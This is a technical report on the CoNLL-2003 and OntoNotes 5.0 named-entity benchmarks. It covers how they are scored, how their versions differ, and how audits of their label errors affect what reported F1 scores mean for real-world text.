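# CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes 5.0 and how well named-entity scores carry over to real-world text

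## The task, the two benchmarks and how they are scored

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each by type, such as person, organisation or place. It is one of the older standard tasks in natural language processing. The Message Understanding Conferences, a series of American competitions in text analysis, included it in 1995. Search engines, question-answering systems and databases of people and companies use NER, usually as an early step, so its mistakes can cause errors in later steps.

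A recogniser is any system that does the task, whether it is a small model trained only for it or a large language model given a prompt. Researchers have ranked English recognisers mostly by their scores on two collections of labelled text, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5.0. CoNLL-2003 is named after the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning, which built a competition around it in 2003. OntoNotes 5.0 came out in 2013 and is several times larger. People who need to process contracts or hospital letters often choose a recogniser by these scores. Whether that is sensible depends on what the scores count, which text they are based on, and whose rules they follow.

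*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, who organised the 2003 competition, explains the task with this sentence: "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad." "U.N." names an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. A mention is one occurrence of a name, with its start, end and type. The word "official" describes Ekeus but is not part of a name, so a recogniser should not mark it.

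### Tags, and how a model learns to predict them

Most recognisers work through a sentence word by word, so researchers convert mentions into one tag per word. In the BIO scheme, the first word of a mention gets a B tag (begin), any further words of the same mention get an I tag (inside), and every other word gets O (outside). The B and I tags also include the entity type. For example, a three-word organisation name is tagged B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG.

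| Word | BIO tag | Tag in the original 2003 files |
|---|---|---|
| U.N. | B-ORG | I-ORG |
| official | O | O |
| Ekeus | B-PER | I-PER |
| heads | O | O |
| for | O | O |
| Baghdad | B-LOC | I-LOC |
| . | O | O |

The right-hand column shows an older variant, usually called IOB, which uses a B tag only when a mention directly follows another of the same type. Both columns encode the same three mentions, but a program that expects one variant and reads the other can still make serious errors (see the section on scorers below).

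Since about 2018 the usual tagger has started from a pretrained encoder such as BERT. This is a neural network that has already learned, from a great deal of unlabelled text, to turn each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the word's context. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on labelled examples of the task. First the encoder's tokeniser breaks words into pieces, so that "Ekeus" may become two or three of them; by a common convention the first piece stands for the whole word. The encoder then computes a vector $h_i$ for word $i$, and one small added layer turns that vector into a score for every possible tag. CoNLL-2003 has nine tags (B and I for each of four types, plus O). OntoNotes, with eighteen types, has thirty-seven. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

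$$p(t \mid i) = \frac{\exp(w_t \cdot h_i + b_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(w_{t'} \cdot h_i + b_{t'})}$$

Here $w_t$ and $b_t$ are the added layer's weights for tag $t$. The training loss for each word is $-\log p$ of its gold label, the tag that human annotators assigned. Each training step adjusts the weights of the added layer and the encoder slightly to reduce this loss. On new text, the tagger outputs the most probable tag for each word.

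Nothing in this procedure makes neighbouring tags fit together. The model chooses each tag separately, and it can perfectly well produce an I-ORG with no B-ORG before it. One remedy scores whole sequences. Chiu and Nichols (2015), in *Named Entity Recognition with Bidirectional LSTM-CNNs*, used an earlier kind of neural network and added a learned table $A$ of transition scores, so that a tag sequence $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for a sentence gets the total

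$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( A_{t_{i-1},\,t_i} + f_{t_i,\,i} \right)$$

where $f_{t_i,i}$ is the network's own score for tag $t_i$ at word $i$. A search procedure called the Viterbi algorithm then finds the sequence with the highest total. If I-ORG almost never follows O in training, that transition gets a low score and the search avoids it. Plenty of fine-tuned encoders do without this step, though, and their illegal sequences land on the scoring program.

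Large language models can instead repeat the sentence with brackets around the names. A small program then turns the brackets into mentions, which are counted in the same way.

### Precision, recall and strict F1

Precision is the share of a recogniser's mentions that are correct. Recall is the share of the gold mentions that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With TP for correct mentions (true positives), FP for mentions the recogniser produced wrongly (false positives) and FN for gold mentions it failed to produce (false negatives):

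$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The score is strict because a mention counts as correct only if it matches the gold mention exactly, in both boundaries and type. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder used this rule, and most of the field has followed them since.

Suppose a recogniser marks "U.N. official" as an organisation and gets the other two names right. The extra word causes two errors. "U.N. official" is a false positive because it is not in the gold labels, and "U.N." is a false negative because it is in the gold labels but not in the output.

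| Output for the example sentence | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three mentions exact | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "U.N. official" for "U.N.", the rest exact | 2 | 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| "U.N." missed altogether, the rest exact | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

The recogniser that found the United Nations but included one extra word scores 66.7, while the one that missed it entirely scores 80. This ranking is backwards for somebody compiling a list of the organisations in an archive, but about right for somebody who feeds the names to a program that looks them up in a database by exact spelling, since a wrong string may do more harm than a missing one. Labelling a person as an organisation counts as two errors, just as including the extra word does.

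Some researchers use more lenient measures that give credit for partial matches. *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) describes a strict count and a lenient one that credits each correct tag separately, and adopts the lenient count on the ground that its entities are less delicate than biomedical ones. In the "U.N. official" case, the recogniser assigns four name tags, three of them correct, and the gold labels contain three. Precision is therefore 75%, recall is 100%, and F1 per tag is 85.7. The same output gets 66.7 under the strict count, so readers need to know whether an F1 score is based on tags or mentions to interpret it.

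The overall figure is nearly always a micro-average. The scorer adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all types and computes a single F1 from the totals, so frequent types affect it most. The CoNLL-2003 test set contains 5,648 mentions, of which only 702 belong to the catch-all type MISC. If a recogniser got 95% of persons, organisations and locations right and 80% of MISC, and output as many mentions of each type as the gold labels contain, its micro-averaged F1 would be 93.1, while the plain mean of its four F1 scores (the macro-average) would be 91.3.

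The effect is far stronger on OntoNotes. *Annotation Errors and NER* (Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala, 2024) gives counts for its corrections to the corpus, which imply that the test set has 22 mentions of languages, 40 of laws and 63 of events, out of 11,257. A recogniser that missed all of these but made no other errors would still score 99.4, so a law firm could learn little from the overall score about whether a model can find statutes.

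### What scorers do with impossible tags

Scoring programs can count different numbers of true positives in the same output, because they must first turn tags into mentions, and some tag sequences don't correspond to any.

Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos (2021), in *SeqScore*, take a fragment of the CoNLL-2003 training text, "his Liberal Democratic party and the Russian Duma". The gold labels have three mentions, "Liberal Democratic party" (ORG), "Russian" (MISC) and "Duma" (ORG). They then consider an output in which both organisations start with I-ORG instead of B-ORG, "Liberal" straight after an O and "Duma" straight after a B-MISC. BIO allows neither transition. Programs in use repair the sequence in at least three ways, and the strict F1 for this fragment depends on which repair is used.

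| Repair | Mentions after the repair | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin: treat a stray I as a B | Liberal Democratic party (ORG), Russian (MISC), Duma (ORG) | 100 |
| Discard: drop whatever starts illegally | Russian (MISC) | 50 |
| Stanza's rule: let the last word set the type | Russian Duma (ORG) | 0 |

The conlleval script, which accompanied the CoNLL competitions, uses the "begin" repair. The rule in Stanza, a widely used language-processing toolkit, was undocumented. The fragment also shows why the older IOB tags can cause errors. Nearly every mention in that scheme starts with an I, so a program that assumed BIO and discarded illegal starts would lose almost all the names in the original files.

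The differences are smaller over a whole test set because most sequences are legal. Palen-Michel and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on news in ten African languages, ten times each with different random starting points, and scored every output under both the begin and the discard rule. Discard gave the higher F1 in all nineteen comparisons, by 0.61 points on average and by at most 1.27, for Kinyarwanda. Four of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers attribute the gap to the double penalty for a wrong mention. Often neither rule recovers the right name, so both produce a false negative, but begin also leaves a wrong mention, which adds a false positive.

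For English, the best-known case is NCRF++, a tagging toolkit whose built-in scorer gave F1 scores roughly half a point higher than the usual external script on models that produced many illegal tag transitions. Half a point on the CoNLL-2003 test set is about 28 mentions, enough to reorder systems at the top of a ranking. Palen-Michel and colleagues checked about a dozen papers with leading CoNLL-2003 results and found only one that stated the tag scheme, the scorer and the repair rule.

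*DeformAr* (2025), a thesis on Arabic NER, still describes missing information about scorers and repairs as a central difficulty. It reports results from seqeval, a common Python scorer, in both its default and "strict" modes. The name "strict" can be confusing because both modes require an exact match between mentions, which is what strict F1 ordinarily means. Seqeval's strict mode also interprets the tag sequence itself more strictly.

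### CoNLL-2003

The English part of CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories from a corpus that runs from August 1996 to August 1997. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder took the training and development articles from ten days at the end of August 1996 and the test articles from that December. Developers train a recogniser on the training set, adjust its settings on the development set and publish its score on the test set. A large share of the test text is sports reporting.

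| CoNLL-2003 English | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 946 | 216 | 231 |
| Sentences | 14,987 | 3,466 | 3,684 |
| Tokens | 203,621 | 51,362 | 46,435 |
| Locations (LOC) | 7,140 | 1,837 | 1,668 |
| Organisations (ORG) | 6,321 | 1,341 | 1,661 |
| Persons (PER) | 6,600 | 1,842 | 1,617 |
| Miscellaneous (MISC) | 3,438 | 922 | 702 |

A token is a word, number or punctuation mark that stands as a separate unit in the file. Other papers give slightly different sizes. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026), a comparison of recognisers, lists 14,041, 3,250 and 3,453 sentences. These are lower than the 2003 figures by exactly 946, 216 and 231, one per article, so the 2003 count evidently includes a marker line at the start of each article. Chiu and Nichols' token counts are higher than the 2003 ones by the same three numbers.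 The mention counts, on which the score depends, are the same.

People at the University of Antwerp labelled the names by hand, mostly following the conventions of the Message Understanding Conferences, which covered persons, organisations and locations. The organisers added MISC for all other names, including adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the "1000 Lakes Rally". Mentions cannot overlap. When one name sat inside another, the annotators usually marked only the outer one, so "University of Antwerp" would be labelled as an organisation and the "Antwerp" inside it would not be labelled separately. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give no figure for how often two annotators agreed. For copyright reasons, the organisers distributed only the annotations, and users had to get the Reuters text separately and combine the two, according to the competition's web page, CoNLL's *Language-Independent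 Named Entity Recognition (II)*.

Sixteen systems took part in 2003. The best reached an F1 of 88.76 on the English test set, and the runner-up reached 88.31. The organisers estimated the uncertainty of each score by drawing 250 random samples of sentences from each system's output and rescoring them. This gave the best system a margin of about 0.7 points either way, and the organisers did not consider its lead over the runner-up significant. That margin matters to anyone ranking recognisers by tenths of a point on this test set, though it narrows somewhat as scores rise.

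They also ran a lookup baseline, which stored the names that always had the same type in the training set and marked them wherever they appeared in the test set, preferring the longest match. It scored 59.61, with a precision of 71.91% and a recall of 50.90%. A recogniser could therefore find about half of the test mentions just by matching names from training text written four months earlier. Unfamiliar documents may not repeat as many of the training names.

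### OntoNotes 5.0

OntoNotes had a much wider purpose. The release notes, *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012), describe a project to annotate a large body of English, Chinese and Arabic text with grammar, the roles that verbs assign to their subjects and objects, word senses, and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Names are one of several layers of annotation. The American defence research agency DARPA supported the work, which was meant to improve machine translation, question answering and summarisation. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data for research, published this final release in October 2013 (catalogue entry, Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*).

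The OntoNotes 5.0 schema has eighteen entity types. Eleven cover names, and the other seven cover values such as dates and sums of money, which the annotators marked in a similar style.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PERSON | People, real or fictional |
| NORP | Nationalities, and religious or political groups |
| FACILITY | Buildings, bridges, roads, airports |
| ORGANIZATION | Companies, agencies and other institutions |
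| GPE | Countries, states and cities ("geopolitical entities") |
| LOCATION | Other places, such as seas and mountain ranges |
| PRODUCT | Vehicles, foods, weapons; services are left out |
| EVENT | Named wars, battles, hurricanes, sports events |
| WORK OF ART | Titles of songs, books and so on |
| LAW | Named documents that have become law |
| LANGUAGE | Named languages |
| DATE | Dates and periods, absolute or relative |
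| TIME | Times shorter than a day |
| PERCENT | Percentages |
| MONEY | Sums of money, with the unit |
| QUANTITY | Measurements, such as weights and distances |
| ORDINAL | "First", "second" and the like |
| CARDINAL | Numbers that fit none of the other types |

An OntoNotes score therefore partly measures how well a system finds dates and numbers, which CoNLL-2003 does not label. The two lists also divide similar categories differently. Baghdad, for example, is a LOC in CoNLL-2003 and a GPE in OntoNotes. The OntoNotes list is also used for other languages. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a standardised collection covering more than fifty languages, includes Greek, Kazakh and Romanian datasets that use the list or something close to it, and a Japanese dataset that extends it to cover even the names of pets.

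Weischedel and colleagues state a target of at least 90% agreement between annotators for every layer. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala, citing an earlier description of the project, report that names were annotated "in a single pass". They also checked the corpus themselves and found many errors. Version 14.0 of the OntoNotes name guidelines describes each type roughly and gives a few examples.

The English text comes from newswire, magazines, broadcast news, broadcast conversation (mostly talk shows), telephone calls, the web, and the Bible. About 300,000 words of the newswire are from the Wall Street Journal, from around 1989, and the project chose stories to avoid purely financial ones such as daily market reports. Another 325,000 words are the English side of a Chinese-English parallel collection, drawn from the Xinhua news agency and the Taiwanese magazine *Sinorama*. Well over half of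 the 200,000 words of general web text is English translated from Arabic or Chinese. The corpus is more varied than a week and a half of Reuters news, but people still selected every part of it, often for reasons unrelated to names.

Not every part of OntoNotes has name labels, and the release notes contradict themselves about which parts do. One passage lists name labels for the New Testament but not for the telephone calls. A later passage reverses this, and the data support the later version. Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes*, counted 362 names in the telephone part of the test set and could compute no score for the New Testament because it had no name labels. *PrOnto* (2023) confirms that these labels are missing. The Old Testament portion has only grammatical trees. Two other groups of text also lack name labels: 546,000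 additional words of the Wall Street Journal, annotated only for grammar and verb roles, and a set of single sentences that the project selected to illustrate word senses.

A missing label looks exactly like an O tag, so if the unlabelled New Testament stays in the training files, a recogniser is trained on many pages in which Peter, Mary and Jerusalem are marked as ordinary words.

### Several versions of OntoNotes

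"OntoNotes 5.0" in a results table identifies a test set less reliably than "CoNLL-2003" does, because the release doesn't specify a split into training, development and test data. Pradhan and colleagues devised the split that most people use, in connection with a 2012 competition on coreference. They chose the test documents from those with every layer of annotation, but allowed any document with the relevant layer into the training data. Because the split comes from that competition, *Sequence Labeling* (2018) calls the dataset "CoNLL 2012" rather than OntoNotes.

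In the version that Chiu and Nichols used, without the New Testament, the sizes are these. Zhan and colleagues supply the sentence counts.

| OntoNotes English, usual split | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 59,924 | 8,528 | 8,262 |
| Tokens | 1,088,503 | 147,724 | 152,728 |
| Mentions | 81,828 | 11,066 | 11,257 |

That makes about 1.4 million tokens, whereas Pradhan and colleagues report 3,637 documents and 2.0 million words for the whole English name layer. Researchers have used other selections all along. Dawborn (2015), in *Named Entity Tagger*, asked a software mailing list which data a published OntoNotes model had been trained on, and listed three candidates: the 2012 split, a different split from a 2014 paper by Passos and colleagues, or every English document with name labels. Chiu and Nichols include the Passos result in the same table as their own,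 with a footnote saying that it came from an earlier release and a different split.

The confusion has continued since then. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) uses 115,812 training, 15,680 development and 12,217 test instances, close to twice the usual number of training sentences. The *ontonotes-conll2012* download contains two English versions, v4 and v12. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CoNLL2012 shared task data based on OntoNotes 5.0* lists one version with 10,539 training, 1,370 development and 1,200 test documents, far more than Pradhan and colleagues counted in the entire name layer. Two F1 scores on "OntoNotes" are comparable only if the papers name the version or at least report matching sizes.

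Even within the standard OntoNotes split, the number of test mentions varies slightly. Pradhan and colleagues scored 11,186, while Chiu and Nichols scored 11,257. More than half of the 71 missing mentions are in the two conversational genres, which fits with Pradhan and colleagues' decision to remove false starts and self-corrections. On CoNLL-2003, Chiu and Nichols used the development set to choose their model's configuration, then added it to the training data for the final run. This is a legitimate use of scarce labels, but it gives a model about a quarter more text to learn from than one trained on the training set alone.

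### What a score on each corpus measures

In OntoNotes, a genre is a type of source, such as newswire or telephone conversation. "Domain" is a looser term, and Pradhan and colleagues concede that the definitions of both terms are vague. In this report, a test is in-domain if its text comes from the same source as the training text, and out-of-domain otherwise. The CoNLL-2003 test set is therefore in-domain for any model trained on CoNLL-2003. The OntoNotes test set is also in-domain for a model trained on OntoNotes, since every genre in the test set also occurs in training.

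Genre still makes a large difference. The table shows F1 on each part of the OntoNotes test set for two recognisers trained on all the genres together: the Stanford recogniser, an older statistical model that Pradhan and colleagues retrained, and Chiu and Nichols' neural network.

| Genre | Test mentions | Stanford recogniser | Chiu and Nichols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 4,696 | 85.50 | 88.39 |
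| Broadcast news | 2,184 | 87.29 | 89.93 |
| Broadcast conversation | 1,697 | 78.66 | 85.23 |
| Magazines | 1,163 | 82.45 | 84.45 |
| Web | 1,137 | 72.56 | 78.38 |
| Telephone | 380 | 67.27 | 72.39 |
| All | 11,257 | 82.42 | 86.28 |

Newswire and broadcast news supply 61% of the mentions in the test set, and telephone calls supply 3%. An overall score of 86 is therefore in large part a score on news, and it is about 14 points higher than the same model's score on telephone calls. Chiu and Nichols suspect that their model did worse on calls because the training data contained little telephone text. These models date from 2013 and 2015, and stronger ones may well have narrowed the gap, but any recogniser's overall score on this test set is weighted towards news in the same way.

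Pradhan and colleagues also warn that their results on spoken text, including telephone calls, are inflated because they used transcripts typed by people, whereas a working system would have to rely on the output of a speech recogniser. They gave the software the correct division into words as well, though this makes little difference for edited English, which simple rules split into words almost perfectly. CoNLL-2003 likewise comes already divided, with one token per line and an empty line at the end of each sentence.

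Real-world text is unprepared, meaning that nobody has selected it, cleaned it, split it into tokens or marked where its sentences end. Examples include a scanned contract with a running header in the middle of a sentence, a chat log and a doctor's dictated letter.

A strict F1 of 93 on CoNLL-2003 means that a recogniser largely reproduces the Antwerp annotators' decisions, using their four entity types and boundary rules, on tidy Reuters stories from December 1996. An OntoNotes score measures agreement with a different set of types and rules, on a broader range of text that is still mostly news. The best results in Zhan and colleagues' January 2026 comparison are 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, from a fine-tuned language model, and 92.07 on OntoNotes, from a 2020 encoder-based system.

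Some of the success on CoNLL-2003 may come from familiarity with Reuters text in particular. Chiu and Nichols tried their network with several ready-made sets of word vectors, each learned from a different body of unlabelled text. Vectors from Wikipedia plus the Reuters archive gave an F1 of 91.62 on CoNLL-2003. The best vectors from Wikipedia and general web text gave 91.09, and a set from Google News gave 90.60. On OntoNotes, which contains almost no Reuters text, the Reuters vectors scored about the same as the Wikipedia-and-web set (86.28 against 86.25). To test whether the Reuters text was responsible, they trained new vectors on Wikipedia and Reuters using the same method as for the web set, and these scored 91.41 on CoNLL-2003. This gain of a third of a point over the web set required no extra labels, only unlabelled text from the same archive as the test set, though other differences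 between the collections could account for part of it.

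## Audits of the benchmark labels

The gold labels of both corpora contain mistakes. One headline in the CoNLL-2003 test set reads "SOCCER - JAPAN GET LUCKY WIN, CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT", and its gold labels mark Japan as a location and China as a person. A recogniser that correctly labels China as a location loses points. An audit is a systematic search for such mistakes, and it usually produces a corrected corpus and new scores.

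Relabelling everything is affordable for a test set of a few thousand sentences but much less so for the two million tokens of OntoNotes, and new annotators introduce mistakes of their own. Most auditors therefore use trained recognisers to pick out labels to recheck.

### Cross-checking

Looking for label errors by checking where a recogniser disagrees with its own training corpus doesn't work very well, because the recogniser has learned the errors too. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) give an example in *CrossWeigh*. In the training sentence "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", the annotators had marked only "Tel Aviv" as the second team. The Flair tagger, trained on this data, cut the same club's name short in a test sentence in all five runs.

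Cross-checking gets round the problem by hiding names from the model that has to judge them. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, did it like this:

1. Collect every distinct name in the corpus and divide the names at random into 20 batches of about 500.
2. Take one batch and set aside every sentence that contains any of its names.
3. Train a recogniser on the remaining sentences.
4. Run it on the sentences set aside. It has never seen the batch's names in training, so it must rely on the context and on whatever it knows from pretraining.
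5. Flag every place where its output differs from the gold labels.
6. Do the same for the other 19 batches, then have people look at each flagged label in its document and decide.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, divided the sentences rather than the names. They split the data into ten random parts. If $e_j$ is the set of names in sentence $x_j$, and $E_i$ is the set of all names in part $i$, the model that checks part $i$ trains only on

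$$\text{train}_i = \{\, x_j : e_j \cap E_i = \emptyset \,\}$$

They used the flags to give doubtful sentences less weight in training. A sentence flagged $c$ times in three repetitions got the weight $0.7^c$, so one flagged every time counted about a third as much as an unflagged one. This raised Flair's F1 on the original test set from 92.87 to 93.19. Without the step that hides the names, the score was 92.88, essentially no gain.

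Wang and colleagues already knew of 186 test sentences with wrong labels, because people had reread the whole test set. Cross-checking with Flair flagged 573 sentences, including 144 of the 186. About three in four flags were false alarms, and the method missed nearly a quarter of the known mistakes. Human review is therefore essential, and an audit that examines only flagged labels will probably miss some errors.

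### The audits of CoNLL-2003

Wang and colleagues hired five annotators to recheck the test set, trained them on the original rules and encouraged them to use search engines. Two people checked each sentence, and they agreed 95.66% of the time. They corrected 186 sentences, about 5.4% of the test set, and published the 2019 corrected test set as CoNLL++. All six recognisers that Wang and colleagues rescored on the corrected set gained between 0.8 and 1.2 points, and the best rose from 93.14 to 94.13. Liu and Ritter later gave the name CoNLL++ to a different collection, the 2020-news test set, so a reported "CoNLL++" score could refer to either one.

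Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, discovered the problem by accident. They were looking for names that the systems of 2003 had missed and modern ones could find, but about a third of the examples they examined had wrong labels. They then searched for labels that whole groups of recognisers rejected. One group was the sixteen systems from the original competition, and the researchers trained the models in the other groups themselves. They deliberately kept these models mediocre, since a model that reproduces the gold labels too well can't expose errors in them.

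The models flagged 3,182 labels, of which 850 were wrong, and the reviewers came across another 470 errors nearby. That makes 1,320 errors in 35,089 labels, or 3.8%. In the test set alone they found 421 in 5,648, or 7.5%. The rate found elsewhere may be lower partly because the models agreed more closely with the training labels and so flagged fewer of them. Nearly half of the errors had the right boundaries but the wrong type, such as Antwerp labelled as an organisation in a sentence about heroin smuggling. The annotators had also labelled "Wednesday" as an organisation.

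Rücker and Akbik started from this corrected version and added links to Wikipedia. An older dataset called AIDA had already linked most of the names in the same Reuters text to Wikipedia articles. Wikidata, a public database of facts, records what kind of thing each article describes, and the researchers used this to derive an entity type for each name. If "William Hill" links to the bookmaker, for example, it can't be a person. Then came three rounds of cross-checking:

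| Round | What the model predicted | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boundaries and type | 1,020 labels | 521 labels |
| 2 | Type only | 709 labels | 98 labels |
| 3 | Boundaries only | 726 sentences | 450 sentences |

CleanCoNLL, the finished corpus, differs from the original in 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. The best recogniser trained and tested on it reached an F1 of 97.1. The researchers also checked by hand 100 supposed errors by one recogniser on each version of the corpus. The recogniser's prediction was actually correct in 47% of the cases from the original and 6% of those from CleanCoNLL.

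The two researchers were also the annotators and the judges, as they acknowledge, which may have biased the 6% figure in their favour. The 47% figure looks more solid because it fits the scores. The recogniser had an F1 of 93.9 on the original corpus, about 6 points below 100. If 47% of that shortfall is not due to the model, its real F1 would be roughly 96.8, close to the 97.0 it scored on the cleaned corpus. Their estimate that about 10% of the original mentions are wrong or missing comes from 100 sentences on which the versions of the corpus disagreed, so it is not a rate for the whole corpus.

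Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, corrected only the test set and tried to keep to the original rules. They compared three earlier corrected versions, including a smaller one called ReCoNLL, and decided each disagreement by hand. Their version changes 457 token labels. It also repairs errors made by the software that split the documents into sentences before labelling. In 43 of the 59 sports reports made up of tables, the software had broken the headline in two, always between the 16th and 20th characters. One document has "Results of National Basketball" as one sentence and "Association games on Friday" as the next. No mention can cross a sentence break, so even a perfect recogniser could not mark the National Basketball Association there. They repaired 63 or 70 such breaks (the paper gives both figures). Three strong recognisers, all trained on the original labels,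 scored 2.3 to 2.7 points higher on the new test set.

Little has been added since. *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites CleanCoNLL and CoNLL# as earlier work. In *OntoKG*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program that assigns types from Wikidata alone to check the labels of 5,429 entities that appear in both AIDA and CleanCoNLL. The program's types matched CleanCoNLL but not the older label in 180 cases, and the older label but not CleanCoNLL in 23. Most of the 23 were places, such as airports, mines and museums, that CleanCoNLL had relabelled as organisations. Rücker and Akbik had used Wikidata to derive many of CleanCoNLL's labels, which weakens the support that the 180 cases give it.

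### The noise ceiling

A recogniser that made no mistakes by the judgement of Reiss and colleagues would still be marked wrong on about 421 of 5,648 mentions when scored against the original test labels, and its F1 would be around 92.5. Real systems score 93 or 94. They can beat the perfect recogniser because some of the questionable labels follow a pattern that also appears in the training set, where a model can learn it.

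Wrong labels create a noise ceiling. Once a system's errors are about as few as the wrong labels, its F1 can still rise, but the higher score may mean that it finds names better or that it has become better at imitating the annotators' habits, and F1 doesn't show which.

A gap of 0.3 points on this test set is about 17 mentions, while 421 labels are in doubt. Zhan and colleagues list four encoder-based systems with scores from 93.04 to 93.64, a spread of about 34 mentions. The 2003 organisers also estimated a sampling margin, which adds to the uncertainty from the labels.

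Rücker and Akbik trained and tested several recognisers on each version of the corpus. On the original, three of them scored within 0.4 points of each other.

| Recogniser | Original CoNLL-2003 | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| FLERT | 93.94 | 96.98 |
| Biaffine | 93.84 | 97.08 |
| ACE | 93.56 | 95.89 |

On the cleaned labels, ACE is more than a point behind. The other two have switched order, but the gap between them is still too small to matter.

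Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, had found the same problem when they sorted five recognisers' mistakes on persons, places and organisations by cause. The weakest made 703 mistakes and the strongest 370, but all five made between 19 and 21 on names that the annotators had labelled inconsistently. The better models handled context better, but this did not reduce their mistakes on those names. For example, the gold labels mark "Finance" in "Finance Minister Eduardo Aninat" as an organisation, although elsewhere the corpus leaves ministries unlabelled in such titles.

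The sixteen systems in the 2003 competition had F1 scores from about 60 to 89. When Reiss and colleagues rescored them on corrected labels, only systems that had been less than half a point apart changed places. An F1 of 94 is good evidence that a system beats one with 88 on this kind of text, but poor evidence that it beats one with 93.7.

### Country or team?

Labelling China as a person is plainly wrong, but the correct label is less clear for Japan in "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title", where the name refers to a football team. The original rules come from the task definition for the seventh Message Understanding Conference, by Chinchor and Robinson (1998), in *Appendix E*. According to Rueda and colleagues, these rules treat a city's name as an organisation when it refers to a local team, but a country's name as a location even when it refers to a national team. In match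 reports, Milan is therefore ORG and Japan is LOC.

This is an awkward rule, and the auditors disagree about what to do with it.

| Version | Parts corrected | Size of the change | National teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 corrected test set | Test | 309 token labels | LOC |
| Reiss and colleagues | All | 1,320 labels | Mostly ORG |
| CleanCoNLL | All | 7.0% of labels | ORG |
| CoNLL# | Test | 457 token labels | LOC |

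Sports fixtures cause a similar problem. In lines such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the original annotators nearly always labelled the visitors as an organisation and the hosts as a location. Wang and colleagues counted one exception in more than a hundred cases and left the labels alone because they were consistent. Rücker and Akbik labelled both teams as organisations. They also found that the version they had started from was inconsistent, with the label changed for Boston in "CALGARY AT BOSTON" but not for New York in "LA CLIPPERS AT NEW YORK".

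Recognisers trained on the original labels scored higher on the 2019 corrected test set and on CoNLL#, which keep the old rule, than on the original test set. They scored slightly lower on Reiss and colleagues' version, which changes the rule. The rule change is a likely reason, because a recogniser that learned the old rule loses points under the new one without having become any worse. The tagger Pooled Flair fell from 93.22 to 92.56 on Reiss and colleagues' version, and rose to 94.04 only after retraining on the corrected corpus.

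The rule change also inflates the count of errors. CleanCoNLL has 1,246 fewer locations than the original and 1,169 more organisations, out of about 2,450 changed or added labels. Much of that shift comes from teams, and some comes from decisions about airports, hospitals and universities. Likewise, national teams labelled as places are one of the two main patterns among the 180 cases that Li and colleagues count as confirmed errors in the older labels, although those labels were correct under the rules the annotators were given.

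The share of labels an audit changes can depend heavily on one decision, such as how to label adjectives. Rücker and Akbik at first gave words like "Italian" the type of whatever they referred to, so "Italian" was labelled an organisation when it referred to a player's team. This rule would have changed 14.9% of the original labels. They then returned to the old rule, which labels such adjectives MISC, and the figure dropped to 7.0%.

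The corrected versions therefore do not agree on a single set of labels. Rueda and colleagues count 622 tokens on which CoNLL# differs from CleanCoNLL, but only 457 on which it differs from the uncorrected original. Someone who wants to compare a new model with twenty years of published scores should use a version that keeps the original labeling rules. An archive that needs to separate football teams from countries would prefer a version that labels the teams ORG, and should both train and test on labels that follow that rule.

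### Football results and commodity prices

Rueda and colleagues also read all 231 test documents and sorted them by topic and format. Sports account for 101, the economy for 67 and world events for 63. Only 139 are ordinary articles in full sentences, while 73 are "data reports", made up of a headline and the contents of a table, such as scores or share prices, and 19 mix the two. The F1 scores below use the corrected CoNLL# labels.

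| Topic and format | Documents | XLM-R FLERT | LUKE | ASP-T0-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World events, articles | 63 | 97.18 | 97.54 | 97.74 |
| Sports, articles | 31 | 95.00 | 96.70 | 93.34 |
| Sports, data reports | 59 | 97.72 | 98.42 | 97.96 |
| Sports, mixed | 11 | 98.09 | 99.81 | 98.22 |
| Economy, articles | 45 | 93.59 | 95.26 | 95.32 |
| Economy, data reports | 14 | 78.38 | 76.66 | 81.91 |
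| Economy, mixed | 8 | 76.27 | 95.58 | 90.27 |
| All | 231 | 95.94 | 97.10 | 96.50 |

All three recognisers do very well on tables of sports results and badly on tables of economic data. The pattern is similar with the original labels, which give scores of 74 to 85 on the economic tables, so bad labels are not the main cause. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 14 documents, but the gap is around 16 to 22 points for every model.

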